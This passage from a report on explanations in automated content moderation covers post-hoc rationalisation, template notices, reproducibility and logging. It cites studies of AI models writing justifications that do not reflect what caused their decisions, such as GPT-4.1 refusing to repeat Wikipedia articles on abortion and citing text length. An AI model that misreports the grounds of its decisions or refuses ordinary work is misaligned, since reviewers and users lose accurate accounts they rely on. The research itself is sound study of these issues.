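Engineers who want to train a model to explain its decisions need examples of good reasoning. Often they have only questions and correct answers, so they give both to a model and have it write the steps in between. In moderation, this would mean showing a model old posts with their verdicts and asking it to explain each verdict.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measure how strongly the known answer shapes such reasoning. They use three measures:

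- Lexical anchoring is the share of the answer's content words that reappear in the reasoning, with more weight on rare words and none on words that were already in the question.
- Trajectory anchoring is the average amount by which seeing the answer reduces the model's uncertainty about the next token.
- Probabilistic anchoring is the share of the initial uncertainty about the answer that the reasoning removes.

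In symbols, for a question *Q*, an answer *A* and reasoning *R* with *T* tokens, trajectory anchoring is

(1/*T*) × Σₜ [H(*r*ₜ | *Q*, *R* before *t*) − H(*r*ₜ | *Q*, *A*, *R* before *t*)]

H is entropy, as before, and *r*ₜ is the token at position *t*. If four continuations are equally likely at some position without the answer (2 bits) and only two with it (1 bit), that position contributes 1 bit. For probabilistic anchoring, if a one-token verdict has a probability of 1/16 before the reasoning and 1/2 after it, the uncertainty falls from 4 bits to 1, so the score is 3/4. Sound reasoning should also make its conclusion more predictable, so a high score is suspicious only relative to the score of reasoning that a model wrote without the answer.

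Instructing the model not to reveal the answer until the end lowered lexical anchoring but raised trajectory anchoring, so the text mentioned the answer less but depended on it more. Peng and colleagues suggest that a model has to keep track of the answer to avoid it, much as people who try not to think of something keep returning to it. An auditor shouldn't conclude that a rationale came before the verdict just because it doesn't mention the verdict until the last line.

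A different method reduced all three kinds of anchoring. The model first wrote an outline of general steps, such as "calculate the ratio", without the specific values, and then expanded it into full reasoning. Models trained on this reasoning scored up to 10 points higher than models trained on reasoning from the "don't reveal it" prompts. But the answer was visible in both steps, so the method weakens the answer's influence but does not remove it.

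### Explaining before or after the verdict

If reasons written after a verdict are suspect, a platform could ask the model for its reasons first, but this might make its decisions worse. Kraisingkorn, Pachtrachai and Modecrua (2026), in *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models*, studied this at the company Amity with models that predict shoppers' behaviour, such as whether a customer will redeem a coupon. The model either answered yes or no immediately or first wrote a short reason in the customer's voice. The immediate answers ranked customers more accurately in 12 of 13 comparisons. In a test that changed only the order, the AUC was 0.736 with the verdict first and 0.649 with the reason first.

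Writing reasons first seems to have made predictions depend less on the best evidence. The strongest predictor was usually something ordinary, such as how often the customer had redeemed coupons before. When one model that had learned to write reasons first did so, the rank correlation between this record and its prediction fell from 0.72 to 0.31, and only 17% of its reasons mentioned the record. Many cited price instead, regardless of the customer. Unlike post-hoc rationalisations, these reasons did affect the predictions, but they made them worse.

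Kraisingkorn and colleagues therefore recommend generating the explanation after the decision, so that it cannot harm the decision. This is good advice for a coupon campaign, but for a moderation notice it rules out any chance that the stated reason contributed to the decision. The trade-off may also be milder than the largest gaps suggest. For GPT-5.5, giving a number before the prose or after it made a difference of only 1.4 AUC points. In some tests, the models that wrote reasons first gave more realistic probabilities, even though they ranked customers less well.

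Asking for a reason can also change the decision. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, had 20 language models choose between pairs of gambles and asked for no explanation, a one-sentence explanation, or a mathematical justification. Asking for one sentence moved most models closer to the choice with the highest expected payoff, while asking for mathematics often moved them part of the way back. Conversational models were more sensitive to these requests than reasoning models, and GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 hardly changed. The experiment didn't distinguish between explaining before and after the choice. Even so, if a platform measures its model's accuracy without explanations and then adds a request for them to the prompt, the measured accuracy may no longer apply.

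### Moderation systems that explain afterwards

In the Bluesky experiments in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, the request for a justification comes in a turn after the verdict, so it can't influence the verdict. The justification also can't have helped to produce the verdict. The prompt requires supporting quotations from the policy for every verdict, including "no moderation".

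The study then compares how often two models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, cited each of the policy's 177 rules on posts that Bluesky had moderated. The rank correlation between their citation frequencies was 0.82 when they gave a post the same label and 0.58 when they disagreed. The researchers take this as a sign that the models judged the policy differently and that this underlies their disagreements. This may be right, but the same pattern would appear if each model found rules to match its label. A model that has just called a post "rude" is likely to quote the definition of "rude", whatever led it to that label. Gemma labelled one crude post about Christ "intolerance" and gave a justification about Christians, while Qwen labelled it "rude" and gave a justification about the language.

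Researchers could distinguish between these possibilities with a version of the photograph swap, replacing Gemma's label in the conversation with Qwen's and then asking Gemma to justify it. If Gemma cited rules for the inserted label as readily as for its own, its citations would be poor evidence of how it had classified the post.

In *REALGUARD*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) try to connect a later explanation more directly to the decision. Their system checks exchanges between users and chatbots rather than social media posts. The guard model feeds its hidden states (lists of numbers inside the model) back into itself up to six times, without writing out its reasoning, and then labels the exchange. If an auditor wants an explanation, a second model writes one from the exchange and the hidden states. The 8B version decides in 57 milliseconds, compared with 792 for a similar system that writes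 its reasons first.

The hidden states did contribute to the decision, so an explanation that reported their content would be an accurate later report. To test the explanations, Liu and colleagues gave each one to another language model, which tried to recover the correct label from it and separately judged whether it was acceptable. The results for the 8B version were:

| What the explaining model received | Label recovery (F1) | Acceptable explanations |
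|---|---|---|
| Exchange and hidden states | 83.86 | 87.73% |
| Exchange only | 82.25 | 83.75% |
| Hidden states only | 82.07 | 58.95% |

Label recovery doesn't distinguish faithful explanations from rationalisations, because a good rationalisation also makes the verdict obvious. The evaluating model could also see the exchange and might have worked out the label from the exchange alone. It was scored on recovering the benchmark's label rather than the guard's, so a faithful explanation of a mistaken decision would have lowered the score.

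As the second row of the table shows, the explaining model did almost as well without any information from inside the guard model. The hidden states evidently add something, but most of what makes these explanations acceptable can be inferred from the exchange alone. In one failure, a user asked whether "digoxen" was fatal and the chatbot answered that it was not. The guard wrongly labelled the answer harmless, and the explanation justified the label by calling the answer factual information. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that explanations can be useful for review without being causally faithful. A more direct test of faithfulness would be to insert the hidden states from a different exchange and check whether the explanation changed.

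*MoMoE*, the system for Reddit moderators, mixes logged facts and guesses in a single note. Several small models, called experts, vote on whether to remove a comment, and each vote has a weight. In one version the system adds up the weights of the experts that voted for removal and removes the comment if the total exceeds 0.5. GPT-4o then turns the log into a note with fixed headings. The paper's example contains these entries:

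| Entry in the note | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Top expert | "Civility and Respect" (0.35) | The log |
| Consensus | Low, 2 of 5 experts | The log |
| Decision and confidence | Remove, 0.58 | The log |
| Salient spans | "go back to your country", "lmao" | GPT-4o's guess |

The logged numbers make it possible to recompute the decision without the top expert's vote. If the two experts in favour of removal had weights of 0.35 and 0.23, which would fit those numbers, the total would fall to 0.23 and the comment would stay up. In the version with classifier-assigned weights and experts on types of violation, a single expert determined 69.3% of the decisions, so naming the top expert is often an accurate explanation of the outcome.

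The experts return only votes, so the log records the decision but not which words mattered. GPT-4o is then prompted to quote up to three passages that "likely led to the moderation outcome", or none if the comment stays up. Its selection of "go back to your country" may well be right, but nobody reran the experts without "lmao" to see whether any vote changed. The note still prints both passages under the heading "Trace", directly below the logged decision.

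The researchers counted a note as reliable if it matched the log, and all 120 notes they checked did. This confirms the votes and weights but not the quoted words, because the log contains nothing to compare those with. A simple improvement would be to move the quoted words to a separate line headed "Possibly relevant words (not tested)".

### How a template rationalises

Template-based explanations can be post-hoc rationalisations even without free-form text, for instance when slots are filled to fit a verdict already reached. If a classifier removes "Artists are parasites" and the extractor has to complete the tuple, it may wrongly return "Artists" as the protected characteristic. The program then prints a notice that looks the same as a correct one.

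How often this would happen in moderation is unknown, but the shopping study gives some idea of the risk. To produce training examples, Kraisingkorn and colleagues told a model each outcome and had it write reasons for it. When the customer had not acted, roughly half of the drafts cited an obstacle that didn't exist for that customer. The researchers removed these by requiring every cited fact to appear in the prompt. Restricting slots to words from the post is a similar check, but it wouldn't catch "Artists", which is in the post.

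A template-based explanation can also be a rationalisation when it gives the nearest reason from a list. For example, MoMoE's training data consists of comments that Reddit moderators had removed, without the moderators' reasons. GPT-4o received each comment and the community's rules, and had to name the rule the comment had most likely broken, even if it was unsure or found no violation. A comment removed by mistake or because of a personal grudge would therefore enter the data as a violation of a listed rule. Two of the researchers checked 140 comments and found 87% of the labels accurate, but they were checking whether the rule fitted the comment and had no record of why the moderator had removed it.

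The researchers grouped the rules under five themes and named the experts after them. The theme "Bad Faith or Unsubstantiated Arguments" includes an anime community's rule against posting "heavily NSFW content" (sexually explicit or otherwise unsuitable material). If the system removed a comment for breaking that rule, the note could give bad-faith arguments as the main concern. To be accurate, the list of reasons needs an option such as "none of these" or "reason unknown", and the program has to be able to print it.

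Template-based rationalisations can be harder to spot than free-form ones. When a model cannot easily justify a removal, its free-form explanation may contain hedged wording, such as that the post "could be seen as" an attack on a group, which alerts a careful reader. A template cannot express this uncertainty unless its designers include a slot for it.

### Two systems with identical notices

Consider two invented systems that have sent out exactly the same notices for a year. System A fills the evidence tuple from the post and applies the decision rule to it. System B removes posts with a classifier, then gives the post and the verdict to an extractor, which fills the same slots. Every notice quotes the post correctly and cites a rule that fits. Reading more notices wouldn't help anyone to work out which system sent them, but the systems' records and some replays would:

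| Check | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Log of what the extractor received | The post | The post and the verdict |
| Log of what the decision step received | The tuple | The post |
| When the program stored the tuple | Before the decision | After the decision |
| Empty a necessary slot and rerun the decision step | The outcome changes to "keep" | The post stays removed |
| Mark a harmless post as removed and run the extractor | Not possible, since it takes no verdict | It may fill slots that it would otherwise leave empty |

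The storage time alone doesn't show that the decision depended on the tuple, because a platform could fill the tuple a second before its classifier runs and then ignore it. The notice would then fail the second of the four premises, that the decision is a function of the tuple. An auditor therefore needs to know what the decision step read, and should rerun that step instead of a copy the platform built for the audit. The platform could also make the records harder to rewrite later by sending an outside body a digital fingerprint of each tuple before acting on the post.

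Part of Bluesky's moderation already resembles System A. A commercial classifier scores each image on 128 classes, and an open-source program applies fixed thresholds to the scores. It adds the label "self-harm", for instance, when the corresponding score is at least 0.96. A notice with the score and the threshold would show what produced the label, but not why the image received that score.

The difference between the two systems matters in practice when a slot is wrong. Suppose that the post "Immigrants are parasites" is about a rock band called Immigrants. The author appeals, and a reviewer empties the slot for the protected characteristic. In System A, the program applies the rule again and restores the post. In System B, the correction does not affect the classifier, so the reviewer has to override it, and the classifier will probably remove the next joke about the band too.

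### Whether a good justification is enough

For most posts the slots will be right, so it may seem unimportant which system sent the notice. On this view, someone whose post was removed wants to know whether the removal was justified, and only engineers care what caused it. The philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach similarly distinguished how someone arrives at an idea from how they justify it. A mathematician's proof is valid even if the theorem was first guessed in a dream.

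The comparison works only if the justification could have failed. A mathematician can't claim a theorem without finding a proof, and a platform can likewise use the later tuple as a second check, restoring the post if a necessary slot stays empty. Suppose a classifier removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly, and an extractor that doesn't receive the verdict leaves a necessary slot empty for 70 of those 100. The platform can then restore those 70 posts, though it will also restore some real violations. If the extractor had to complete every tuple, the platform would restore none of the 100. When the check can fail, the filled tuple is one of the causes of the outcome, because the platform would have restored the post without it.

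Even a strict check can't reveal unequal enforcement. Suppose that supporters of two political parties each write 1,000 posts that break the rule on insults, and that a classifier removes 900 of the first party's posts and 300 of the second's because of a bias in its training data. All 1,200 notices could quote a real insult and cite the right rule, which would make them valid justifications. But a supporter of the first party couldn't learn from her notice why the platform removed her post and not a similar one from the other side. To find out, someone would have to change only the party in the posts and run the classifier again.

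A good justification therefore shows whether the platform was entitled to remove a post, but often not why it did. A platform that uses System B with a strict check can easily be honest about this by changing its template. The wording "We removed your post because it makes a dehumanising comparison" claims a cause that the system can't support. An accurate version would be "An automated system flagged your post, and a separate check found that it makes a dehumanising comparison."

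## Reproducibility: does the same case get the same answer and the same reason?

Suppose a platform sends this more accurate notice and the author appeals. The platform runs the case again with the same post, policy and models, but this time the separate check finds no dehumanising comparison. The notice may have reported the first run faithfully, but it is a weak justification if a second run an hour later would have contradicted it.

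Whether a result is reproducible depends on what someone repeats and what they hold fixed. For a template-based explanation, there are at least five possibilities:

| What should come out the same | What stays fixed |
|---|---|
| The text | The tuple, the decision and the template |
| The tuple | The post and the extractor |
| The decision | The post and the whole system |
| The decision and its ground, after a harmless rewording of the post | The system and the meaning of the post |
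| The decision and its ground, after a model update | The post and the policy |

A template guarantees only that the same tuple produces the same text, and only if the program doesn't choose at random between wordings. In a system that decides from the tuple, the same tuple also gives the same decision, provided that nobody changes the rule or its thresholds. The decision can also stay the same when the tuple changes. If the extractor quotes "are parasites" on one run and "parasites" on the next, the post comes down both times with slightly different notices. In a system that decides before extracting the tuple, a classifier can remove a post on every run while the extractor finds a different ground each time.

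Like errors, small instabilities add up across slots. If each of a tuple's three slots gets its recorded value in 97% of reruns, independently of the others, the whole tuple stays the same in 0.97³, or about 91%, of reruns. With six such slots, this falls to 83%. If the slots tend to change in the same reruns, fewer reruns are affected and the whole tuple stays the same more often, but never in more than 97% of reruns.

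### When nothing has changed

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token and normally picks one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness, to zero makes the model always pick the most probable token, so the same input should produce the same output.

In practice, outputs still vary at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) reports a test in which Qwen3-235B, a large open model, was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting. It produced 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

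The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. The order in which a server adds numbers depends on how many requests it is processing together, and therefore on how many other people are using it. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can determine which one the model outputs, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

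This gives evidence tuples a modest advantage over free-form rationales. Filling a slot from a list takes only a few tokens, whereas a long paragraph has hundreds of places where a near-tie could occur. But a near-tie between "protected characteristic" and "none" would matter much more than one between "Queens" and "New York City", which are both correct.

Engineers can remove this source of variation. When Thinking Machines Lab replaced the operations responsible with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the server's load, all 1,000 answers were identical. The new versions were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the method to SGLang, a widely available program for running models. *Understanding and Mitigating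 Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan et al., 2025) instead proposes storing a model's weights in 16-bit precision but doing all the calculations in 32-bit, which makes the rounding errors smaller. A platform that rents its model from a provider probably can't make either change itself.

### How often verdicts change

Rerunning a model often makes little difference to its overall accuracy. In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) ran moderation filters for chatbots five times on the same material, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it. The standard deviation of accuracy was at most 0.74 percentage points in all 45 set-ups. However, the test items were deliberately unambiguous, and runs with similar accuracy can still reach different verdicts on individual posts. If two runs are each right about 90% of the time, they may make the same mistakes and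 agree on every post, or make entirely different mistakes and disagree on about 20%.

Counting the changes in individual verdicts is more informative. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports five passes of Jev, the judge in the main *SemTree* experiments, grading answers against written criteria. Depending on how the researchers framed the question, 2.9% or 3.3% of the verdicts on one dataset changed at least once. Every change occurred where Jev's average probability was within 0.1 of 0.5. If this also holds in moderation, the answer that cleared the seaweed calcium advert, with a probability of 0.51, might change on another run. A platform could send such answers to a human reviewer. In a smaller check in the same study, the language model Luna gave the same verdict twice on only 71 of 82 items.

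Much larger changes can come from the prompt. To save money, platforms can put many posts into one prompt and ask for a verdict on each. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, tested this on 2,000 social media comments, which models rated for harm, and 2,000 short student answers, which they graded. Each prompt contained 25 items. The results for five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters were:

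| What differed between two runs | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|
| Only numerical noise | 0.5–2.1% |
| The labels of the items or the wording of the instruction, whichever had more effect | 4.2–8.4% |
| The random grouping of items into prompts | 11–22% |

For the harm ratings alone, regrouping the comments changed 13% to 16% of decisions. Four larger models were more consistent, but regrouping still changed 6% to 15% of their decisions on the two tasks. When a model judges the twelfth comment in a prompt, its context already contains the other 24 comments and its own eleven earlier verdicts, and both influence its output. A post could therefore be removed partly because of what strangers wrote in unrelated posts, and a notice built from the post's own words would not mention that influence.

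Accuracy barely registered the problem. For the five smaller models, the AUC differed from that of one-at-a-time judging by between −0.033 and +0.010. Xie and Alanwar explain the contrast with a simple model in which each item has a score and the decision depends on whether the score exceeds a threshold. If the threshold splits the items in half and the surrounding items account for a small share *D* of the variation in scores, then regrouping changes roughly this share of decisions:

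√(2*D*) / π

A share of 1% changes about 4.5% of decisions, and a share of 10% changes about 14%. The percentage of decisions changed is larger than the share because many items lie close to the threshold, where a small change is enough to alter the decision.

Taking a majority vote over nine orderings of the same 25 items still left 52% to 60% of the verdict changes between groupings in place. The majority verdict over fifteen different groupings differed from the one-at-a-time verdict on 8% to 18% of items, so grouping also shifts verdicts systematically. On harm, one model flagged 49% of comments when judging them one at a time and 31% when judging them in groups. Xie and Alanwar recommend judging ambiguous items one per prompt and reusing the processed instructions to recover most of the savings from grouping.

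The model's own probabilities aren't a reliable way to detect this kind of instability. The model graded one student answer "correct" with a probability of 0.97 when it saw the answer alone, but "partial" with a probability that rounded to 1.00 when it saw the answer in one of the groups. A rule that sends only answers with probabilities near 0.5 to a person would have missed it. Easy tasks are much less affected. When the models sorted restaurant and other reviews by whether they gave at least four stars, regrouping changed only 3% to 4% of decisions.

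### Equally accurate models that disagree

Even a system that always returns the same output may owe that output to chance. When engineers train a classifier, a random seed (a number that initialises the random choices) sets some of its starting weights and the order of the training examples. Calabrese and colleagues trained RoBERTa on PLEAD five times and changed only the seed. They then tested the five classifiers on ordinary test posts, on posts altered to catch models that rely on individual words, and on three sets of sentences that probe specific abilities. From the best adversarial score to the worst, the results were:

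| Seed | F1 on ordinary test | Adversarial test | Neutral mentions of groups | Positive mentions of groups | Attacks on individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80.45 | 56.70 | 53 | 76 | 57 |
| 2 | 79.04 | 54.10 | 61 | 55 | 51 |
| 1 | 79.04 | 52.27 | 59 | 49 | 72 |
| 4 | 80.74 | 47.18 | 34 | 63 | 57 |
| 5 | 80.74 | 35.69 | 21 | 23 | 52 |

The F1 scores alone gave no reason to prefer seed 4 to seed 5. Yet the classifier trained with seed 5 wrongly flagged more than three quarters of the friendly sentences about groups, compared with just over a third for seed 4. Calabrese and colleagues conclude that the classifiers had learned different things, such as reacting to the names of groups. If a platform used one of these classifiers to remove posts and a template to cite the rule on dehumanising comparisons, posts could be removed for quite different reasons but receive the same notice, depending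 on the seed used in training.

The adversarial scores need careful interpretation because a rewording test is fair only if the edits preserve each post's meaning. This test adds words typical of hateful posts to harmless ones and assumes that the correct label stays the same. But Calabrese and colleagues point out that adding "#kill" to a post that names a protected group can turn it into a threat, in which case a model is right to change its verdict. A platform testing whether its notices stay the same when posts are reworded should have people confirm that each edit, such as correcting a spelling mistake or adding a full stop, leaves the meaning unchanged.

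Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, measured how often seeds affect individual posts. They trained one toxicity classifier 40 times with different seeds and kept the 35 versions whose error was close to that of a published model. They did the same with a second classifier and kept 16 of 20. Two measures describe the disagreement between versions:

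- Arbitrariness is the share of posts on which at least two versions give different labels.
- Pairwise disagreement is the share of pairs of versions that give different labels to a post, averaged over all posts.

If 5 of 35 versions call a post toxic and the other 30 don't, 150 of the 595 possible pairs disagree, so the post's pairwise disagreement is 25%. For arbitrariness, one dissenting version out of 35 would have been enough. Across four datasets, the results were:

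| Classifier | Versions kept | Arbitrariness | Pairwise disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ToxiGen | 35 | 34.2% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Jigsaw | 16 | 23.9% | 6.9% |

The lower percentages are more relevant to a platform that retrains its classifier once, because they estimate the share of posts that the new version would label differently. Arbitrariness can only grow as researchers add versions, so the larger number of versions may explain part of the gap between 34.2% and 23.9%.

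Gomez and colleagues compare these classifiers to a judge who flips a coin in a third of cases, and argue that this violates freedom of expression and procedural justice even when the outcome is right. One could object that a platform uses a single version, which treats everyone who writes the same words alike, so chance enters only when engineers train the model, and that any enforceable rule has to draw a somewhat arbitrary line. But legislators publish the lines they draw, while users can't discover where a classifier draws its line, and the platform can't either unless it trains other versions for comparison.

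The figures probably overstate the problem on an ordinary platform, because the datasets consist largely of hard cases. The better of the two published models got only 58% to 83% of the posts right, depending on the dataset. The versions disagreed more on posts that had divided human annotators, but they also disagreed on some that the annotators had labelled unanimously, so difficulty doesn't fully explain the disagreement. For the ToxiGen classifier, arbitrariness also varied by target group, at about 35% for posts attacking LGBTQ people and about 30% for posts attacking women or men.

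### After a model update

Replacing a model changes more than a new seed does. Gao and colleagues built one *SemTree* tree for a small judge that ran on their own computers, then had Jev answer its questions instead. The tree got only 47.87% of the ShARC test cases right. A new tree, built from Jev's own answers, got 64.39%. The new tree also drew on a different set of questions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rebuilding. However, the two judges clearly understood at least one question very differently. On the same 5,243 cases, their answers to question R0Q03 were:

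| Judge | Yes | No | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local judge | 199 | 5,044 | 0 |
| Jev | 2,156 | 1,843 | 1,244 |

Given these totals, the judges must have disagreed on at least 3,201 cases, or 61%. If a template had printed the answer to R0Q03, switching judges would have changed the printed answer in most cases but left the template's wording the same. Engineers who replace an extractor therefore have to recheck what each slot now records and whether the old decision rule still suits it.

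An update that improves a system can also change many decisions. Gao and colleagues later added questions written in response to the new tree's errors, which raised its accuracy by 3.31 points, to 67.70%. These questions corrected 975 wrong decisions but made 701 right ones wrong, a net gain of 274 correct decisions. At least a fifth of the 8,276 decisions changed.

After a model update, the decision to act on a post sometimes stays the same while the stated reason changes. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* compares the labels that different models gave to posts Bluesky had moderated. Gemma 4 and Gemini 3.5 mostly gave the same labels, but Gemini labelled many of the posts that Gemma called "intolerance" or "threat" as "rude", and a smaller number as "safe". An author might accept that her post was rude and still want to contest a notice that gave "threat" as the reason.

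Providers don't always announce updates. When Waibl and colleagues compared their results with a run from about six months earlier, most filters' detection rates had moved by less than two points, and changes in the researchers' own testing software explained most of the larger shifts. But GPT-5.2's detection rate for harmful requests had fallen by 4.3 points, and they couldn't find out why. They point out that the software and hardware running a model can change while its name stays the same. Grok 4.1 Fast was no longer available, so nobody could rerun its decisions.

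Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, looked for unannounced changes by regularly asking chatbots to repeat Wikipedia articles. (This tests a chatbot's refusals, not the moderation of users' posts, but the difficulty of detecting a change is the same.) In September 2025, GPT-4.1 began to refuse more articles about abortion. To check whether this was chance, the researchers repeated four requests 100 times each:

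| Article | Explicit refusals out of 100 |
|---|---|
| History of abortion | 100 |
| Abortion | 88 |
| Anti-abortion movements | 75 |
| Skilled worker | 0 |

The model had not refused the article on anti-abortion movements in the regular checks. At a refusal rate of 75%, two runs would disagree 37.5% of the time (2 × 0.75 × 0.25) even if the model hadn't changed. An appeal body that reruns a case once and gets a different answer therefore has only weak evidence that the model has changed, because the case may always have been borderline.

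The reasons were also unstable. Almost 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the text. In one such refusal, the article was long, but the model had repeated longer articles more than 380 times. Dai and colleagues doubt that these explanations reflect what caused the refusals.

### What to log

Because models vary and disappear, a platform can't count on reconstructing an old case by running it again. It needs a record from the time of the decision that contains:

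- the post as the system saw it, including images, any surrounding conversation and any other posts in the same prompt
- the version of the policy
- the exact version of each model, with its prompt and settings
- the evidence tuple
- the scores, such as the probability behind each slot
- the thresholds in force
- the version of the template
- any human override, with the reviewer's identity and grounds

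Each item covers a different way a rerun could go wrong. Without the post as it was originally judged, an auditor might examine a version that its author has since edited. Without the threshold, a score of 0.72 could justify either outcome. A model's name doesn't identify the version if it is an alias for whichever one is newest. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the main runs requested "jev-latest" and didn't record which version answered. The only evidence of the version is a separate test from the same day, in which every response came from version 1.13.0.

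*SemTree* organises such a record by storing the questions, the judge's answers and the tree as separate objects, each with its own version. It also saves each answer under the full wording of its question, so if a question is reworded, the system queries the judge again instead of reusing the old answer.

With a complete log, an auditor can run the stored tuple through the stored decision rule and template and should get exactly the original decision and notice. This works even after the extractor's model has been retired, which is an advantage over a free-form rationale. But it confirms only the steps after extraction. Checking whether the tuple itself was stable requires running the extractor on the post several times while the model is still available, and ideally recording how often the extractor returned each slot value.

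A platform could also save the first answer for each post and return it whenever the same post comes up. Every rerun would then match, but the extractor would be no more stable. Two users who wrote almost the same sentence could still get different results, so an auditor should ask for reruns that bypass the saved answers.

### Stable and wrong

An extractor can make the same mistake every time it runs. Calabrese and colleagues trained their slot-filling model with five seeds and examined its output on 50 posts. All five versions made the same types of error, including a tendency to attach an insult to the wrong target. Checking whether reruns, or even retrained models, agreed would not have revealed these errors; someone had to read the posts to find them.

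Changing reasons are more informative, but what they show depends on how the system decides. If a fixed classifier removes a post for the same cause on every run, but the notice cites an insult on Monday and a threat on Tuesday, at least one notice is wrong or incomplete. If the system decides from the tuple, both notices could be faithful, because each run may have decided on a different ground. The decision then rests on an unstable reading of the post, which is a good reason for a person to review it.

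At the other extreme, a program could print "This post broke our rules" after every removal. This text would be perfectly reproducible with any model, seed or server load. It would also be the same if the post had broken no rule or the platform had removed it for an unrelated reason, so reproducibility is not evidence of correctness or faithfulness. The post's author would also not know which words or rule to contest.

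## What readers learn from fixed and free explanations

Interpretability, in a practical sense, is what a particular reader can do after reading an explanation that she couldn't do before, such as predict the next decision, find an error or contest the outcome.

The same information can help one reader and not another. A post's author can predict from a notice that quotes "are parasites" and names immigrants as the target that "Immigrants are rats" would also be removed. A recorded probability of 0.51 would probably mean little to her, but it would help an auditor find doubtful decisions.

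Researchers often measure something easier, such as whether readers like an explanation. These ratings are weak evidence of interpretability in this sense, because readers can like an explanation that doesn't help them predict or check anything.

### The argument for a trade-off

Someone who distrusts templates could argue that reproducibility costs interpretability:

1. To come out the same every time, an explanation needs a fixed form.
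2. A fixed form can express less than free text.
3. Hard cases need explanations that express more.
4. So reproducible explanations are worse at explaining hard cases.

Explanations don't need a fixed form to be reproducible. Thinking Machines Lab got a language model to give 1,000 identical answers, and the same method would work for free-form rationales. But a fixed form makes explanations easier to compare, because a program can check whether two tuples match, while someone has to judge whether two differently worded paragraphs give the same reason. A tuple may also stay the same under a new model version, whereas a paragraph will nearly always change.

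Fixed templates can express less than a language model, which could write any sentence that a template can print. Because a reader receives only one explanation, this restriction matters to her only if that explanation lacks something she needs.

### Fixed text and post-specific structure

Calabrese and colleagues tested this in 2024 with 25 experienced professional moderators at Snapchat. Each moderator judged 2,400 posts from PLEAD in three blocks of 800. In one block, they saw only the post. In another, they also saw a generic explanation, a paragraph describing the rule the post supposedly broke. In the third, tags on the post marked the target, the protected characteristic and the abusive words. The order of the blocks varied between moderators, and nobody saw the same post twice.

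Compared with seeing only the post, the results were:

| | Generic paragraph | Tagged words |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in time per post | +0.02 s (not significant) | −1.34 s |
| Moderators who became significantly faster | 20% | 36% |
| Moderators who became significantly slower | 28% | 12% |
| Said they used the explanations consistently | 8% | 60% |
| Said they looked only when in doubt | 80% | 32% |
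| Said they ignored them | 12% | 8% |
| Preferred this form | 8% | 84% |

The tags cut the average time per post, 18.14 seconds, by 7.4%. At that rate, a moderator would save about 22 minutes on 1,000 posts that would otherwise take five hours. Neither kind of explanation changed accuracy significantly.

Both kinds of explanation were fixed, so the same record would always produce the same display, but only the tags contained anything about the post itself. An experienced moderator already knows the policy, so she learns only which rule to consider from a policy paragraph, while the tags also show her where to look. An objection to canned text therefore doesn't necessarily apply to templates with slots.

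The conditions favoured the tags, which came from human annotators because the best model at the time got about half of its structured output wrong. The researchers then deliberately added errors. A tenth of the posts were harmless but had tags that made them look like violations, and another tenth were hateful but had a wrong tag. The explanations for the other 80% were correct, but some moderators still complained about the mistakes. The saving might disappear with a less accurate extractor.

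The order of the blocks also affected moderators' speed. All three moderators who became slower with tags had seen them in their first block, when they may still have been getting used to PLEAD's posts, which differ from Snapchat's. A platform that introduced tags permanently might therefore save somewhat more time than the study's average.

The study didn't include free-form rationales, so it can't show whether tags are better or worse. It also measured how quickly moderators reached a decision, which is not quite the same as what they understood. The tags appeared on the post itself, whereas a notice with the same words in a sentence would require the reader to spend time finding them in the post.

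### One record in three wordings

For a direct comparison of templates with a language model, the closest evidence comes from machining. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring with multi-evidence reasoning in CNC machining*, built a system that estimates from vibrations how worn a cutting tool is. A program stores the evidence in a record: the estimated wear, the classifier's confidence, the five most influential measurements with their trends, a second classifier's opinion, and a recommended action. The researchers turned each record into a report in three ways:

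- A basic template inserted the values into fixed sentences, one after another.
- An enhanced template also grouped the measurements by whether they supported the estimate, described each trend as sustained or reversing, mentioned any disagreement between the classifiers, and matched the urgency of its wording to the recommended action.
- A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, wrote the report from the record under detailed instructions.

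Three engineers, each with more than ten years' experience, rated the reports for 100 records from 1 to 5 without knowing which method had produced them:

| | Basic template | Enhanced template | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows what to do next | 3.12 | 3.82 | 4.03 |
| Clarity | 3.18 | 3.77 | 4.16 |
| Confidence in deciding | 2.98 | 3.58 | 3.92 |
| Overall quality | 3.06 | 3.67 | 4.10 |

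The engineers liked the language model's reports best, but the enhanced template achieved 59% to 77% of the model's improvement over the basic template. Most of the benefit came from organising the evidence, which a few fixed rules can do. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model's remaining advantage comes from relating pieces of evidence to each other. In one borderline case, two measurements supported the estimate and three counted against it. The enhanced template's rules also cover such conflicts, but the model connected this one with trends that had reversed.

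A moderation template could use similar rules. After the removal notice for "Immigrants are parasites", the program might add:

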